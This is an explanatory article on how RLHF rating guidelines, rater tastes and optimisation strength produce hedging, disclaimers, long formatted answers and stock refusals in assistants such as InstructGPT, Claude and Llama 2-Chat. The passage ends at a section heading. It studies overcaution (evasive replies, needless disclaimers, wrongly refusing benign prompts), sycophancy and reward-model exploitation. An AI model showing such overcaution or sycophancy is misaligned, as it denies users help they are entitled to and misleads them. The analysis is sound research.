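# Rating guidelines as a source of disclaimers, hedging and length in AI assistants

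## How a sentence in the guidelines can become a model's habit

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece after learning from very large collections of human writing. This first stage of learning produces a fluent text predictor. To turn it into an assistant, developers collect judgments about which of several answers to the same question is better, then train the model toward the better kind. Many of these judgments come from paid raters, who follow written instructions, called rating guidelines, on what makes one answer better than another. Some of the most familiar habits of assistants may come from these guidelines.

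*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant and a forerunner of ChatGPT. In one example, InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It first claimed that nobody could predict this accurately, then discussed the weight of the ball, the material of the pumpkin and the distance between the two, and listed several possible outcomes, the last of which was that the pumpkin would be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues chose the example to show a fault, noting that the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspected that their own instructions to raters had contributed to the hedging.

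Assistants hedge reflexively when they express doubt or list several views on a question that has a clear answer. They also attach stock disclaimers, such as advice to consult a professional. They break short answers into headings and bulleted lists, and they write more than the question calls for. A reader can see all of these surface features in the text whether or not the answer helps.

### The route from instruction to habit

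Suppose raters follow a reasonable guideline to favor answers that are honest about uncertainty. A rater compares two answers to a medical question that seem equally accurate, but only one ends with advice to see a doctor. The rater needs knowledge to judge whether doubt is warranted, but can see at a glance that an answer contains words of doubt. In such comparisons, the answer with the extra sentence wins somewhat more often than it loses.

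Raters' choices also depend on the alternatives. GPT-3, the model from which InstructGPT started, answered the pumpkin question by saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the cannonball would bounce off it. Most people would rightly prefer a paragraph of hedging to that answer.

Real guidelines contain many instructions, and some favor disclaimers while others discourage them. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that a harmless answer avoids bad real-world advice, and that in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, a slightly safer answer should beat a much more helpful one. Both points favor a disclaimer. The same instructions counted excessive length and rambling against an answer. They also gave "It's not totally clear" as the wrong reply to a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail, because the right reply rejects the premise. For the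 training data, raters instead put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The roughly 40 contractors who did the rating agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and to save money the researchers collected only one judgment for most pairs. With that much ordinary disagreement, a preference of a few points for caveats can't be detected in any single judgment.

The developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much raters would like a given answer to a prompt. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare per prompt. The training data includes the raters' choices but not the text of the guidelines, so any feature of an answer that helps predict those choices can raise its score, whatever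 the raters' reasons were.

Finally, the assistant answers another set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels). The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. This guards against over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

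Some methods remove steps between the guideline and the habit. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains the model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model, though it aims at the same optimum. In other methods, an AI grader replaces the rater. The grader is a language model that reads the written principles, sometimes with a rubric, a checklist of criteria for the specific prompt. The wording then affects the score with no human choice in between.

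Guidelines also reach the model through example answers. Before any training on comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues had raters write answers to about 13,000 prompts, under the same labeling instructions that guided their choices, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. If raters end every medical answer with a referral to a doctor, the model learns to do the same before anyone has expressed a preference for it. Imitation alone can hardly explain long answers from InstructGPT, though, because its example answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens (word-pieces) on prompts from contractors and 39 on prompts from customers.

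### A 60% preference, worked through

A slight lean among raters is enough to produce a strong habit, and the standard mathematics of the method shows why. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

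The difference r(A) − r(B) is therefore the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Suppose raters pick the answer with a caveat 60% of the time, all else equal. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the caveat adds ln 1.5, about 0.41, to the reward. A difference in quality that raters recognize nine times in ten corresponds to ln 9, about 2.2. A caveat will therefore seldom raise a bad answer's reward above a good one's, but it can determine which of two good answers gets the higher reward.

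Training then looks for the assistant with the highest average reward, minus β times its drift from the starting model. (The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Rafailov and colleagues give the solution, which earlier work had already derived:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y under the starting model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β means a weak penalty, so training can change the model more. The formula multiplies the caveat's starting odds by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5 to the power 1/β.

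If 5% of answers had a caveat at the start, the odds of a caveat were 1 to 19. At β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and become 3 to 1, so about 75% of answers now have a caveat. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 3,300 and the share is about 99%. The table gives the share at the optimum for other starting points, assuming the same 60% preference.

| Share at the start | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
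|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 22% | 94% |
| 5% | 7% | 75% | 99% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% | 99.9% |

None of the cells in the table contains 60%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the penalty, which pulls the result toward the starting model. At β = 1, the assistant would reproduce the raters' 60 to 40 split only if the starting model were evenly divided. If the starting model is at 5%, the assistant ends at 7%, far below 60%. Replacing the penalty's measure of drift with another does not remove the skew.

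These percentages describe an idealized optimum. Actual runs stop earlier, and some algorithms rescale the rewards, so nobody can carry the β from a published recipe straight into the table. The direction of the effect holds much more generally. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a formula for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Training changes its frequency by

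p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's frequency in the starting model, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over answers with and without the trait. The trait spreads when m₁ exceeds m₀. If the starting model shows it never or always, p(1 − p) is zero and nothing moves.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then drew several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement won more often on those prompts and less often on the others. They also show that a figure like 60% can mislead. Under weak optimization, the effect depends on the average log odds over pairs, so a few pairs in which the caveat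 loses overwhelmingly can outweigh many in which it wins narrowly.

Even a lean well below 60% has consequences. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a case in which 20% of judgments shift by 15 percentage points. The overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap is 0.12. At β = 0.1, that would more than triple the odds of the favored answer. They are writing about raters under psychological strain, for which they offer a hypothesis and no direct data, but the arithmetic applies to any lean that raters share. Collecting more judgments averages out independent mistakes but doesn't remove a shared lean. Guidelines can create such a lean because all the raters on a project use them.

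### One bonus for every conversation

The worked example assumes that the reward model has learned a single bonus for caveats and applies it in every context. Suppose a caveat helps in only one conversation in five and makes no difference in the rest. Raters who make no mistakes would pick the response with the caveat every time it helps and choose at random otherwise. Overall, they would pick it 60% of the time (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50%).

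A reward model that could identify the fifth of conversations where a caveat helps would lead the assistant to add one to nearly every answer there and to only 5% of answers elsewhere. If every caveat earns the same bonus, then at β = 0.1 the assistant adds one to 75% of answers in both groups, and three in five of all answers carry a useless caveat, even though no rater has made a mistake. Mild distaste for useless caveats would not prevent this. If raters rejected them 55% of the time, caveats would still be preferred in 56% of all comparisons, and the assistant would add one to 37% of answers. The bonus disappears only when raters reject useless caveats 62.5% of the time.

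Actual reward models take more account of context than this. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that the match between an answer and its prompt moved scores 4 to 18 times as much as the answer alone. Still, a reward model can detect that an answer is on topic without detecting whether a caveat in it is useful. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets and compared their predictions on pairs inside and outside the training data. On unfamiliar pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple cues, including length and compliance with the request, and they got exceptions to those cues right mainly by memorizing them. In one dataset, the exceptions included choices in favor of a disclaimer. A reward model can therefore learn a crude general penalty for a surface feature as well as a bonus,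 depending on what raters chose.

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the worked example. They built preference data in which most pairs compared an answer that met a checkable instruction with one that failed it. In the remaining 10 or 20% of pairs, both answers were equally correct, and the one with words such as "possibly" and "maybe" won. They trained a reward model on each mixture, then used it to train an assistant with 8 billion parameters. With the 20% mixture, the assistant began to hedge heavily, and its correctness rose at first and then fell. Its answer to a riddle about a casino ended up with "possibly" in clause after clause. With the 10% mixture, correctness also slipped, but the hedging did not escalate in the same way. This is good evidence that the choices in preference data can shape an assistant's behavior.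 The experiment doesn't test whether guidelines shape those choices, because the researchers wrote the preference for hedging into the data themselves and no rater read a guideline.

### Four possible sources and their traces

A habit in the finished assistant can have at least four sources, and each should leave different traces.

If the wording of the guidelines causes the habit, raters given different guidelines should make different choices on the same pairs of responses, and raters' choices should shift when a new version takes effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking the labels for these shifts around guideline updates. The habit should also appear first on the topics the guidelines cover. For example, a sentence about medical advice should produce disclaimers on medical questions before other questions. If developers use different guidelines, their assistants should differ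 in the same respects.

Raters take a shortcut when they judge by an easy cue, such as length, instead of making the check that the guidelines require. Such shortcuts should appear even where the guidelines discourage the feature or don't mention it. Raters who are told to mark down rambling answers and still pick the longer one are not following the wording. The effect should grow where checking is hard or time is short, change gradually over a working session, and weaken among experts who use the same guidelines.

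When the trouble lies in how developers combine and optimize the judgments, the assistant adds caveats far more often than raters' choices would warrant. Their share rises as β falls or training continues, and drops when developers change the algorithm but keep the labels. Viswanathan and colleagues saw hedging decline with the same preference data when they grouped nearly equal scores and gave each group a single reward. Distortion can also arise before the assistant is trained. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the data omit some circumstance that influenced the choices, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, in effect by how often each one beats the alternatives. This ranking ignores how strongly people feel, so if six people in ten mildly like a caveat and four find it a serious nuisance, the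 caveat wins, even if people would on average be better off without it.

If a habit comes from the starting model or its example answers, it should appear before any training on comparisons, and a reader should be able to find it in the examples. Two assistants trained against the same reward model from different starting points should end up different, as they do in the table.

The sources multiply one another's effects, which limits what it means to say that guidelines explain a share of the habit. In the worked example, caveats rise from 5% to 75%. Without the raters' lean they would stay at 5%, and with the lean but with β = 1 they would reach only 7%, so the 70-point rise can't be divided between the two causes. Experiments can still measure how much the habit changes when developers alter only the guidelines.

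### What raters are there for

A rater who follows the guideline to the letter may or may not have made an error, depending on the rater's role. Coyne (2026) describes three views of that role in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, for instance about what users want. Or they may hold authority, as a representative panel whose decisions give the developer reason to act even when the developer disagrees.

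Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened raters for agreement with them. On this view, a rater who rewards hedging because the guideline asks for it has done the job. If the designers would have chosen the blunt answer about the pumpkin, the sentence in the guideline is badly drafted, and they are free to overrule the rater's label.

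If raters serve as evidence about what users want, the same label is an error when users would have wanted the blunt answer. A detailed instruction then does harm even when raters follow it perfectly, because it overwrites the information the developer was paying for. Anthropic's early work leaned toward this view, and its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The objection goes further under the authority view, because a guideline that settles the matter in advance takes the decision away from the people who were supposed to make it. For this reason, Coyne regards authority and extension as incompatible.

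Guidelines rarely make clear what role raters are meant to play. An instruction to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless leaves raters to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. Coyne expects the resulting labels to reflect a mixture of these, and suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

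## What developers have reported about their own models

Developers can see the guidelines, the raters' choices and the finished model together, which outsiders rarely can. Several have described a fault in their own assistant and what they think caused it. Like case reports in medicine, these accounts have no comparison group. They can make a cause plausible, though some include details that count against the developer's explanation.

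### Hedging in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that raters were told to reward "epistemic humility", meaning candor about the limits of one's knowledge. It suggests that this instruction may be part of the reason the model hedged, because raters may have tended to favor answers that hedge and the reward model may have learned that preference. It gives no figures for this effect. Raters ticked boxes for invented facts, harmful advice, opinions and moral judgments in each answer, but had no box for hedging.

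The instructions printed with the paper fit this explanation poorly because they don't mention humility. The closest instruction is to avoid "information with questionable authenticity", and its example is the Hillary Clinton question, which calls for a firm reply. A rater who followed this text closely would have had good reason to mark down the pumpkin answer, which also rambles. But these instructions were for the final evaluations, and raters had different priorities when they produced the training data. The researchers also amended the instructions during the project and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Raters could have received advice about humility in any of these ways, so the printed text neither confirms nor refutes the explanation.

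Some of InstructGPT's sample answers help narrow down the source of its hedging and padding. In one, a user pasted in a news story and asked for one good and one bad sign in the job market. The rater who wrote the example answer stated both as facts. InstructGPT wrote that a good sign "could be" recent job gains, "signaling a possible overall improvement". In another, a user defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using it. The rater wrote 14 words. InstructGPT repeated the definition, which the evaluation instructions explicitly discouraged, and then wrote a 39-word sentence. GPT-3's replies to both prompts were useless, but they didn't hedge. In these two cases, the hedging and padding probably came from the training on comparisons, not from the example answers or the starting model. Two samples from a hand-picked set can't show how often this happened.

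When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT began with "There is no guaranteed way" and then gave practical tips, so its hedging was not simply caution about harm. The researchers attributed its willingness to help to the priority on helpfulness in the training data.

The researchers proposed to reduce hedging by collecting prompts chosen to expose it, and did not report trying a new instruction. The strength of training may also contribute to hedging. The researchers trained versions with stronger and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model, but they compared these versions by raters' overall scores and benchmark results, not by how much each version hedged.

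A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed underspecified instructions to raters as a source of unwanted behavior. It mentioned excessive hedging nearby but didn't link the two. OpenAI's remedies included a reward from an AI grader with a written rubric. When instructions don't cover a case, raters have to rely on their own taste. This differs from the fault suspected in InstructGPT, where raters may have applied an instruction too broadly.

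### Long answers from ChatGPT

When it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI (2022) warned that the model was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as a reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed over-optimization and raters' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which biased the training data.

Raters who prefer answers that look comprehensive are taking a shortcut. OpenAI did not say that its guidelines had asked for length, and it had earlier told InstructGPT's evaluators to mark down long, rambling answers. It trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection, and reused the InstructGPT dataset. If ChatGPT's raters had similar instructions, they rewarded length in spite of them. This is an inference, because the launch note doesn't include the instructions. The note also doesn't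 measure the preference or estimate how much over-optimization added to it.

A preference for longer answers doesn't explain why the model kept repeating one particular phrase, since any padding would have made the answers longer. The repetition may have come from the example conversations OpenAI collected. Raters wrote both the user's and the assistant's side, and they could consult suggestions written by a model. They could have copied a phrase that model already favored into the examples, and the next model could then have learned it from them. OpenAI did not report whether this happened.

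In the same note, OpenAI described a problem that better wording could not fix. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the person writing the example answer can rely only on their own knowledge. An expert's confident example may teach the model to sound confident about things it doesn't know, while a cautious example from someone less sure may teach it to hedge about things it does know. OpenAI also reported that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

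### Evasive answers at Anthropic

Anthropic's early assistant often gave canned replies to sensitive questions, such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced the habit to raters, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. Anthropic had asked them to choose the more harmless answer, and the researchers note that an assistant that replied "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but completely useless. Raters could therefore have produced the habit just by following the instruction.

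A footnote gives another possible cause. Anthropic had asked raters to pick the more *harmful* reply at each step of the conversation. A rater doing this has little reason to think about what a thoughtful refusal would look like, and an empty reply will seldom be the more harmful one. Both explanations concern the task that Anthropic set, but the first would call for a better definition of a good answer, and the second for asking raters to pick the less harmful reply.

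For its next round of tests, Anthropic told raters that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful one to the more evasive one. Raters made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. The researchers used these to calculate Elo scores, which rank the versions by their wins and losses against one another. In the earlier work, the assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless had scored far above the one trained only to be helpful. This time the gap was much smaller, and the harmlessness score of the assistant trained for both fell in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was becoming more evasive as training went on, while raters were now marking evasion down.

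The scores moved in the direction one would expect from the new wording, but the wording was not the only change. Anthropic had previously recruited raters mainly through Upwork and MTurk and now used workers from Surge AI, and the underlying language models had also improved. Anthropic used the new instruction only for testing and did not train on the judgments made under it. The case therefore offers some evidence that instructions affect how raters score a model, but none that the new instruction made a model less evasive.

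### Written principles and a new stock phrase

To reduce evasive answers, Anthropic had an AI judge harmlessness instead of human raters. In this method, Constitutional AI, a helpful model answers a provocative prompt, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and revises it. Anthropic trained a new model on the revisions. An AI grader then compared pairs of the new model's answers, using a principle for each comparison, and Anthropic used its 182,831 judgments to train the reward model. Human raters still judged helpfulness, in 135,296 comparisons. The "constitution" was a set of 16 short principles chosen ad hoc for research, and is not the far longer document that Anthropic published under that name in 2026. Under one principle, the grader was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

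The resulting assistant was almost never evasive. When training went too far, however, it became harsh or added boilerplate to most of its answers to provocative prompts. Asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, it said that they never can. It then offered to listen if the user was struggling and ended with "You are valid, valued, and cared for," though nothing in the question suggested distress.

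Human haste or fatigue can hardly explain the boilerplate, because no human judged these answers for harmlessness. But an AI grader can also take shortcuts, and a line of reassurance is an easily spotted sign of a friendly person. Bai and colleagues attributed the boilerplate to over-training, but their remedies addressed both the wording of the principles and the strength of the training signal.

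The developers rewrote some principles to steer the grader away from over-reactive or accusatory answers, and the assistant's behavior seemed to improve. They also drew one of the 16 principles at random for each comparison, which gave more robust scores than using the same principle throughout. A quirk in one principle's wording then affects only about a sixteenth of the judgments, though a bias shared by all 16 would still affect them all.

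Two other remedies kept the principles unchanged but altered how the grader's answers became training data. If the grader gives answer A a 60% chance of being better, a "hard" label records a win for A, while a "soft" label records 0.6. If the grader gives the more reassuring answer a 60% chance in every pair, hard labels record that answer as the winner every time. With soft labels, the reward model learns only the small gap from the earlier worked example. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better.

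Soft labels don't help when the grader reasons in writing before it answers, because by the end it has usually committed itself and its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped them, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. A range of 20 to 80% helped slightly and a range of 40 to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower one. The reward formula shows how much this can matter. A 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, an 80% label to 1.4 and a 60% label to 0.41. At β = 0.1, the idealized optimum multiplies the odds of the favored answer by about a million for the 80% label, but only by 58 for the 60% label. (The cap applies to each pair. If A narrowly beats B and B narrowly beats C, the gap between A and C can be larger.)

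Clamping never changes which answer the grader prefers, so an improvement from clamping suggests that the strength of the signal contributed to the boilerplate, while an improvement from rewriting the principles suggests that their wording did. Bai and colleagues saw both improvements, but they judged them by reading answers and did not report how often the boilerplate appeared before and after each change, so both causes remain possible. The revised answers from the first stage may also have contributed, since later training can amplify a phrase only if the model already produces it sometimes.

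### Llama 2 and the recommended order for safe answers

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's guidelines for Llama 2-Chat, an assistant released in 2023. The guidelines recommended that a response first deal with any immediate danger, then explain the potential risks to the user, then give further information if possible. Unqualified medical, legal and financial advice was one of three broad categories of risk. When a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, raters writing example answers had to put being harmless ahead of being informative and helpful.

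Meta's evaluators could count a missing disclaimer as a safety violation. Llama 2-Chat had relatively more violations in the category of unqualified advice than in other categories, partly because its answers sometimes lacked a line such as "I am not a professional". This is the clearest sign in any of these reports that a developer's standards called for a stock disclaimer. These standards were used in the final evaluation, but Touvron and colleagues cautioned that they probably favored Meta's own model, which suggests that training relied on similar ones.

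After only a few thousand example answers, the model had learned the recommended structure of addressing safety concerns, explaining why a topic might be sensitive and adding helpful information, often in more detail than the average rater wrote. Some of its phrasing may also have come from the examples. In one, the user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the answer refuses and continues, "I suggest focusing on positive and constructive feedback". The trained model also used "I suggest focusing on" when it declined to write a scam email and when it declined to supply jokes for a comedy roast. The match is consistent with imitation, but a single printed example can't establish the source of such a common phrase.

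Touvron and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data. They trained six versions of the model, using from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples and the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples. The table shows the versions' replies to a request for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, with the scores from Meta's two reward models.

| Safety data used | Reply | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
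|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Jokes, no disclaimer | not given | not given |
| 1% | Jokes, then a line against hurting feelings | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Jokes, then a reminder that they are only jokes | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | "I can't satisfy your request, I'm just an AI", a lecture, then milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | The same opening, then advice without jokes | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | The same opening, then advice without jokes | 0.93 | 0.38 |

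A disclaimer appears with the smallest amount of safety data, and a stock refusal replaces it as the amount increases. The average helpfulness score over Meta's test prompts stayed level, and even the version with all the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Wrong refusals were much more common on 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, and they increased with the amount of safety data. The experiment shows that safety data can produce disclaimers and refusals, but it can't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the raters' tastes or the phrasing of the examples, because all three entered the data together.

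The habits also spread to topics where they made no sense. When asked what the dish "sex in a pan" tastes like, the version trained on half the safety data called the question offensive and suggested a "qualified healthcare professional or a trusted adult". A guideline on health advice might justify such a referral for a medical question, but the model gave it in response to a question about food.

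Some of Meta's written instructions reached the model without passing through a rater. Using a method called context distillation, the developers put an instruction before a risky prompt, collected the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. One instruction said that when in doubt, it was better to "point out what is problematic with the human's question" than to say "I don't know". Others gave a template for each category of risk. When the developers requested a silly guide claiming that the moon landing was faked, a general instruction to be harmless produced the opening "I can't satisfy your request, I'm just an AI", although the phrase "I'm just an AI" does not occur in that instruction. With the template for false information, the model roughly followed the prescribed structure by refusing, recommending fact-checking and inviting further questions.

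Touvron and colleagues found that context distillation could make the model respond with generic concerns. Asked whether the Republican Party's elephant meant that Republicans were fat and lazy, it lectured on stereotypes instead of explaining the symbol's origin in a 19th-century cartoon. They therefore used the method only on risky prompts and kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the old one. That filter may have let many stock refusals through, since the scores in the table rise steeply when the refusal appears. They acknowledged that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far" and that users might see too many refusals or "too many safety details".

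Training may not have caused every refusal that users saw. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that *Llama 2*'s evaluations used a safety prompt, which Meta later released as the default system prompt in its official code. A system prompt is an instruction that the model receives before each conversation, so it can produce cautious answers even if the training data do not.

### A verbal tic traced to one reward

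OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a more trivial habit in more depth. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and the use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The increase was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

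The system prompt for the Nerdy personality called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but the published parts don't mention goblins. To find the source of the goblins, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with creature words, so in effect it rewarded an easy sign of playfulness.

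OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Part of the spread may have come from OpenAI's reuse of model-written answers as examples to imitate. It found many mentions of goblins among the examples for GPT-5.5. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training and still mentioned goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction against this in Codex, its coding assistant.

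This is stronger evidence than a developer's suspicion, because the comparison held the task constant and OpenAI tracked the habit through training. It shows that a style rewarded in a small part of a product can spread to the rest, which makes it more plausible that disclaimers learned on medical or legal questions could also spread. But OpenAI did not publish the criteria behind the Nerdy reward or test a reworded version. The wording may have encouraged whimsical creatures, or the scoring model may have favored them regardless of the wording.

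### The comparison that is missing

None of these developers published a comparison in which only the wording of the rating guidelines changed. Anthropic came closest with its new test instructions, but it also changed the workforce. Meta varied the amount of safety data, and the different instructions it tried in context distillation were for the model, not for raters. The InstructGPT paper called for more study of how different sets of instructions affect the data and, ultimately, the model's behavior.

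Case reports also cover only what developers notice and choose to investigate. OpenAI began looking into ChatGPT's verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar, and checked for mentions of goblins because a safety researcher happened to see a few. Developers are less likely to investigate a habit that everyone has come to expect. None of these accounts explains why assistants break short answers into headings and bulleted lists.

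A developer could test the suspicion about InstructGPT by dividing raters from the same pool into two groups and giving both the same pairs of answers, with the sentence about humility in only one group's instructions. The difference in their choices would show the sentence's effect on raters. Training a model on each group's choices, with the same starting point and settings, would show how much of that effect carries over to the assistant. Human judgments make such a test expensive, but an AI grader can repeat the task with a sentence added. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), adding one sentence that offered money for definite answers raised a model's unsupported labels from 17.0% to 29.3%.

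## What preference data show about raters' own tastes

If people prefer long answers, lists or confident wording without being told to, guidelines aren't needed to explain why AI assistants write that way. Researchers look for such tastes in preference datasets, which pair two answers to the same prompt and record which one a person chose. Some of the most useful data come from Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a website where members of the public put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Voters get no detailed guidelines, so they are a rough comparison group for paid raters.

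### Votes without guidelines

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analyzed 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from the summer of 2024. A language model judged which answer in each pair had more of a given trait, and the researchers compared these labels with the votes. They measured each trait's strength, which runs from −1 to 1, by multiplying the share of pairs that differ in the trait by how far the votes agree with the label beyond chance. If every pair differed in formatting, a strength of 0.17 would mean that the more formatted answer won 58.5% of the time. If only half the pairs differed, it would mean that the more formatted answer won 67% of those pairs.

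| An answer with more of this trait | Strength in Arena votes |
|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Length | 0.16 |
| Factual correctness | 0.11 |
| Examples | 0.10 |
| Confident statements | 0.10 |
| Refusal to answer | −0.05 |
| Admission of limits or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| Avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Conciseness | −0.09 |

Formatting and length rank above correctness in the preference data. This could happen even if voters care more about truth than about bullet points, because two answers nearly always differ in length, but often both are correct or the voter can't tell which one is.

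Formatted answers also tend to be long, so a taste for formatting is hard to tell apart from a taste for length. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained a small neural network to learn 32 recurring features, so they didn't have to choose traits in advance, and to describe the difference between two answers with about four of them. A language model then put each feature into words. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant. On Arena, headings, lists and bold type added 19 percentage points to that chance. Voters therefore seem to like formatting itself, not only the extra text that comes with it.

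Arena's operators also adjusted for these tastes in August 2024, when they introduced a ranking that controls statistically for length and formatting. GPT-4o mini ranked lower as a result, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher. Such a correction can go too far, because an answer that covers more of the question is usually longer.

A developer that wanted votes would have good reason to make answers longer and add formatting. The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that competed on Arena in spring 2025 differed from the version Meta released. Findeis and colleagues gave the released version the same prompts and compared the answers. In almost every pair, the Arena version's answer was longer (strength 0.97) and used more bold and italics (0.96). The comparison can't show why the two versions differed, but tuning for public votes would produce this pattern even without a rating guideline.

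### Changing one feature at a time

Votes alone can't show that raters prefer lists, since better models may also write more lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to change only one feature at a time, as far as possible. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). A language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both would have any other side effects of rewriting.

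For each feature, people judged 100 pairs. Each pair received three judgments, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three commercial language models judged pairs made in the same way. People and models both favored lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often as people did.

People and reward models had different preferences on other features. Averaged over the five features, the presence of the exaggerated feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, and they chose the vague version far more often than people did. This kind of vagueness is close to the fault in InstructGPT's pumpkin answer. A reward model can therefore push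 an assistant toward such answers even if the people whose judgments the model imitates dislike them.

To see where the reward models could have learned this, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data on which all four had trained. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, raters had chosen the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The formula from the first section converts that rate to a reward gap of 0.64, which at β = 0.1 would raise the share of answers with lists from 5% to 97%. The true effect of lists could be smaller or larger, because the comparison doesn't hold length or quality constant.

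In the training data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, but raters favored jargon less in the experiment, where it was the main difference between the answers. Technical terms may often accompany knowledgeable answers in ordinary data, so the reward model learns to score the terms highly even when the knowledge is missing.

The researchers reduced the problem without changing any guideline. They added the unwanted feature to rejected answers and trained the reward models further on the altered pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the models had already matched people's taste and the extra training taught them to dislike lists too much.

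### Is a taste for length a shortcut?

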